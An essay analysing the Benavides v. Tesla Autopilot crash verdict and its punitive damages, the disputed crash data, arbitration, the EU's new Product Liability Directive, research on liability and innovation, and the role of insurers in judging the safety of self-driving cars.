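Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla, so the case's deterrent effect depends mostly on whether the appeals court upholds them.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. Tesla said the victims' experts had not named a single comparable car with all three features they wanted: geofencing, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. That is a demanding test, because it rules out General Motors' Super Cruise, which had offered the first two since 2017. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that the third feature might also brake for phantom threats and cause a rear-end collision.

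Tesla's argument about the cause is harder to dismiss. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers have at that junction. But McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and a driver who expects that will see less risk in reaching for a dropped phone.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

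The punitive damages look vulnerable. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that Tesla could not face punitive damages over another Autopilot death, because its system was state of the art and met industry standards. But Judge Bloom thought the evidence against Tesla was stronger in this case. Tesla also says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

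A company that fears lawsuits can try to change the law instead of changing its product. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. It also reports that a Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driver assistance died in committee in March 2026, and that Tesla has lobbyists working on the subject.

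### The missing crash data

Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a file showing what its cameras had detected. The victims' lawyers began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had never received the complete file, but the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) states that the file was on Tesla's servers all along.

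In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker found a copy of the data in October 2024 on a chip from the wrecked car. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company repay the cost of recovering it.

The file showed that the car had detected a vehicle 170 feet away and a pedestrian 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers either distance in less than two seconds. Tesla said the file helped its defence by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The family had waited more than five years for evidence that both sides called important. The hacker says he could not recover such data from a new crash because Tesla has since tightened access.

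In a separate Florida death case, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had disregarded two court orders "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard", according to Electrek (2025). Electrek's later article on the appeal appears to mistakenly attribute this finding to the Benavides case.

### Could $243 million change a release decision?

The revenue and profit below come from Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and 胡 reported the market value in early December 2026.

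| Tesla's finances | Amount | The verdict in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $94.8 billion | About 22 hours' worth |
| Net profit in 2025 | $3.8 billion | About 23 days' worth |
| Market value | $1.68 trillion | About 6 cents a share |

If delaying a robotaxi cut Tesla's market value by just 1%, shareholders would lose as much as they would from 69 such verdicts. Geofencing Autopilot, however, would not have delayed a launch, though it would have annoyed some owners and reduced the data Tesla collected. The prospect of several large verdicts might have made geofencing worthwhile.

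Tesla turned down an offer to settle this case for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports, so it apparently did not expect to lose. If only the money mattered and losing meant paying $243 million, refusing made sense only if Tesla put its chance of losing below about one in four. It may also have wanted to discourage other lawsuits. Now that a jury has ruled against it, Tesla has reason to think it is more likely to lose future cases. Electrek estimates that lawsuits could cost Tesla up to $14.5 billion in total, nearly four years of profit at the 2025 rate, although many of those claims may fail.

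A threat to sales seems to have worked faster than the verdict. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing within about two months.

### Why a human driver reduces the company's bill

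Before the Benavides case, Tesla had persuaded juries to blame the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides was the first case with a victim outside the car, who had no control over how McGee used the system.

Even then, Tesla avoided paying $86 million in compensation because McGee shared the blame. If a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel had caused the same crash, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, plus any punitive damages. A company that sells both products therefore has a stronger financial reason to make its robotaxis safe than to do the same for its driver assistance, which far more people use.

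Victims of driverless car crashes still face some obstacles. Another motorist may share the blame, as the Nissan driver did in the Cruise collision. American courts also haven't settled whether to judge driving software like a human driver or like any other product. Showing that the car ran a stop sign might be enough if courts judge the software like a driver, but if they judge it like a product, the victim may have to pay experts to find a flaw in a neural network.

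### Settlements and arbitration

Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they gave up "a lot of money" by refusing a confidential settlement, because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial. In September 2025, shortly before another trial was due to start, it settled a case over the death of a 15-year-old boy on undisclosed terms. A settlement costs the company money, so it can still deter harm, but other victims and engineers never see the evidence.

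Arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court, also keeps disputes out of public view. Tesla's American order agreement requires arbitration and rules out class actions, unless the buyer opts out in writing within 30 days. Buyers can still win. One received a $10,600 refund in 2025 after an arbitrator found that Tesla had not delivered the self-driving features he paid for, and the case became public because he talked to reporters.

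An arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it, which is why the Benavides family could go to court. Robotaxi passengers may be in a weaker position because they accept a company's terms in an app. In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a couple injured in an Uber had to arbitrate because Uber's terms had been accepted on the wife's phone, apparently while their daughter was ordering food.

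Most humanoid robots so far have gone to businesses, under contracts that outsiders rarely see. A worker injured by a robot usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right. But the worker, who has not signed the purchase contract, can sue the robot's maker. Someone who buys a home robot may have signed away the right to a trial, but an injured guest has not.

### The European Union's new rules

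A new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Both directives impose strict liability, so a victim only has to prove that a defective product caused the harm. The new directive makes three changes that matter for AI-driven machines.

1. Software counts as a product, whether a company sells it separately or inside a machine. A victim could therefore sue the AI supplier as well as the robot maker. Makers are also responsible for defects that their updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety while they control the product.
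2. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective.
3. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

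American courts already give victims broad rights to evidence, so the second change mostly brings European victims closer to the rights Americans have. The penalty for withholding evidence could be harsher than in Florida, though, where Tesla only had to repay costs. Courts will have to decide whether the presumption applies to a company that honestly failed to find a file.

European law also treats shared blame differently. If a defect and a careless driver together injure a bystander, the victim can recover full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then seek a contribution from the driver. Under this rule, Tesla would initially have owed all $129 million in Benavides instead of a third. But Tesla's total bill would probably have been much smaller in Europe, because the directive provides no punitive damages and European courts award far less than American juries for pain and grief.

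Companies can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they last controlled the product. Countries may restrict this defence, so the outcome of a case involving a neural network could depend on where it is heard.

Each member state must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't sue a private company under the directive itself. They have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

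### Does liability make products safer?

Tesla and its supporters say that large verdicts discourage innovation. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) tested this idea on medical implants. Around 1990, many patients sued over faulty jaw implants. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers, and large chemical companies stopped selling materials to implant makers.

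Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this shock. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, while patents for the materials did not fall significantly. The comparison is persuasive because suppliers' fear of lawsuits rose suddenly, for reasons unrelated to whether implant makers were running out of ideas. But patents don't measure safety, so the study can't show how many of the lost inventions would have helped patients.

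The suppliers withdrew because they earned almost nothing from implants and could lose a fortune in lawsuits. A large AI laboratory might likewise refuse to supply a small robot maker if it could be liable for every injury. This is a danger of the EU's approach and a point in favour of integrated makers, whose own AI division cannot stop supplying them. Unlike these suppliers, Tesla earns the profits from the product that exposes it to lawsuits.

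Other research finds that liability can encourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) estimated that average liability costs raised American manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by 15%. Only very high costs reduced innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to buy safer equipment.

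Evidence on accidents is also mixed, partly because liability affects users as well as makers. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, and pilots and owners took more care. A robotaxi passenger can't do the same. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated that American laws reducing drivers' liability to each other increased road deaths by about 10%. Both results suggest that liability works best when it falls on whoever controls the danger, which in a driverless car is the company.

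Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are the most sceptical that lawsuits make products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, they argue that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give companies much of their incentive to make widely sold products safe. They found little evidence that lawsuits had added to safety, and estimated that legal costs exceed the money victims receive. Their argument is weaker for robotaxis and humanoids in the United States, because there are no federal standards for the driving software or the robots, and many of the people at risk are not customers.

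### Insurers as judges of safety

When insurers set prices, they judge a vehicle's safety from outside the company that makes it. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving was steering. Tesla gave Lemonade access to data from the cars showing when the software is driving and which version is running, so Lemonade could raise its price if an update caused more crashes.

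The discount is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lemonade offered it before it had a long record of claims under the new policy, and a small insurer may accept early losses to win customers. The discount also applies only to supervised driving. Older evidence from insurers was less encouraging. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined BMW and Nissan cars with driver assistance and found little sign that it prevented crashes. Swiss Re's study of Waymo's driverless cars is much stronger evidence because it uses actual claims.

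Insurers also have little reason to care about the worst injuries, because policies cap what they pay. If a driver's policy pays at most $100,000 per victim, two victims cost the insurer $200,000, even if a jury values their losses at $129 million. A system that prevents hundreds of dented bumpers but occasionally kills someone could therefore earn an insurance discount. California requires companies that run driverless cars to have $5 million of insurance, but that is still only 4% of the compensation in the Benavides case.

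Insurers also have a financial interest in how lawsuits end, since they pay when businesses lose. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members hold nearly 63% of the market, co-signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla.

When an outside insurer pays for a crash, it can often sue the manufacturer to get its money back. Under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible. An insurer with thousands of claims can afford experts that a single victim can't, and it may notice a recurring fault.

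Tesla's insurance business has no reason to sue Tesla, but it does give the company a direct stake in preventing ordinary crashes, because Tesla pays for the repairs and injuries that its policies cover. Claims and related costs came to about 103% of Tesla's insurance premiums in 2024, compared with about 66% across the industry, according to S&P Global. A company that hopes to sell self-driving software can afford to lose money on insurance, so a low price from Tesla is weaker evidence of safety than the same price from an independent insurer.

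Tesla also decides how to handle a claim when its software may have contributed to the crash, and blaming the driver could protect the company from a recall or a larger lawsuit. In October 2025, California's insurance department took action against Tesla's insurance business and its partner over long delays and unfair denials of claims, though it did not allege that they were hiding software faults. Because Tesla generally covers its own product liability, no outside insurer has to examine its driving software before taking on the risk.
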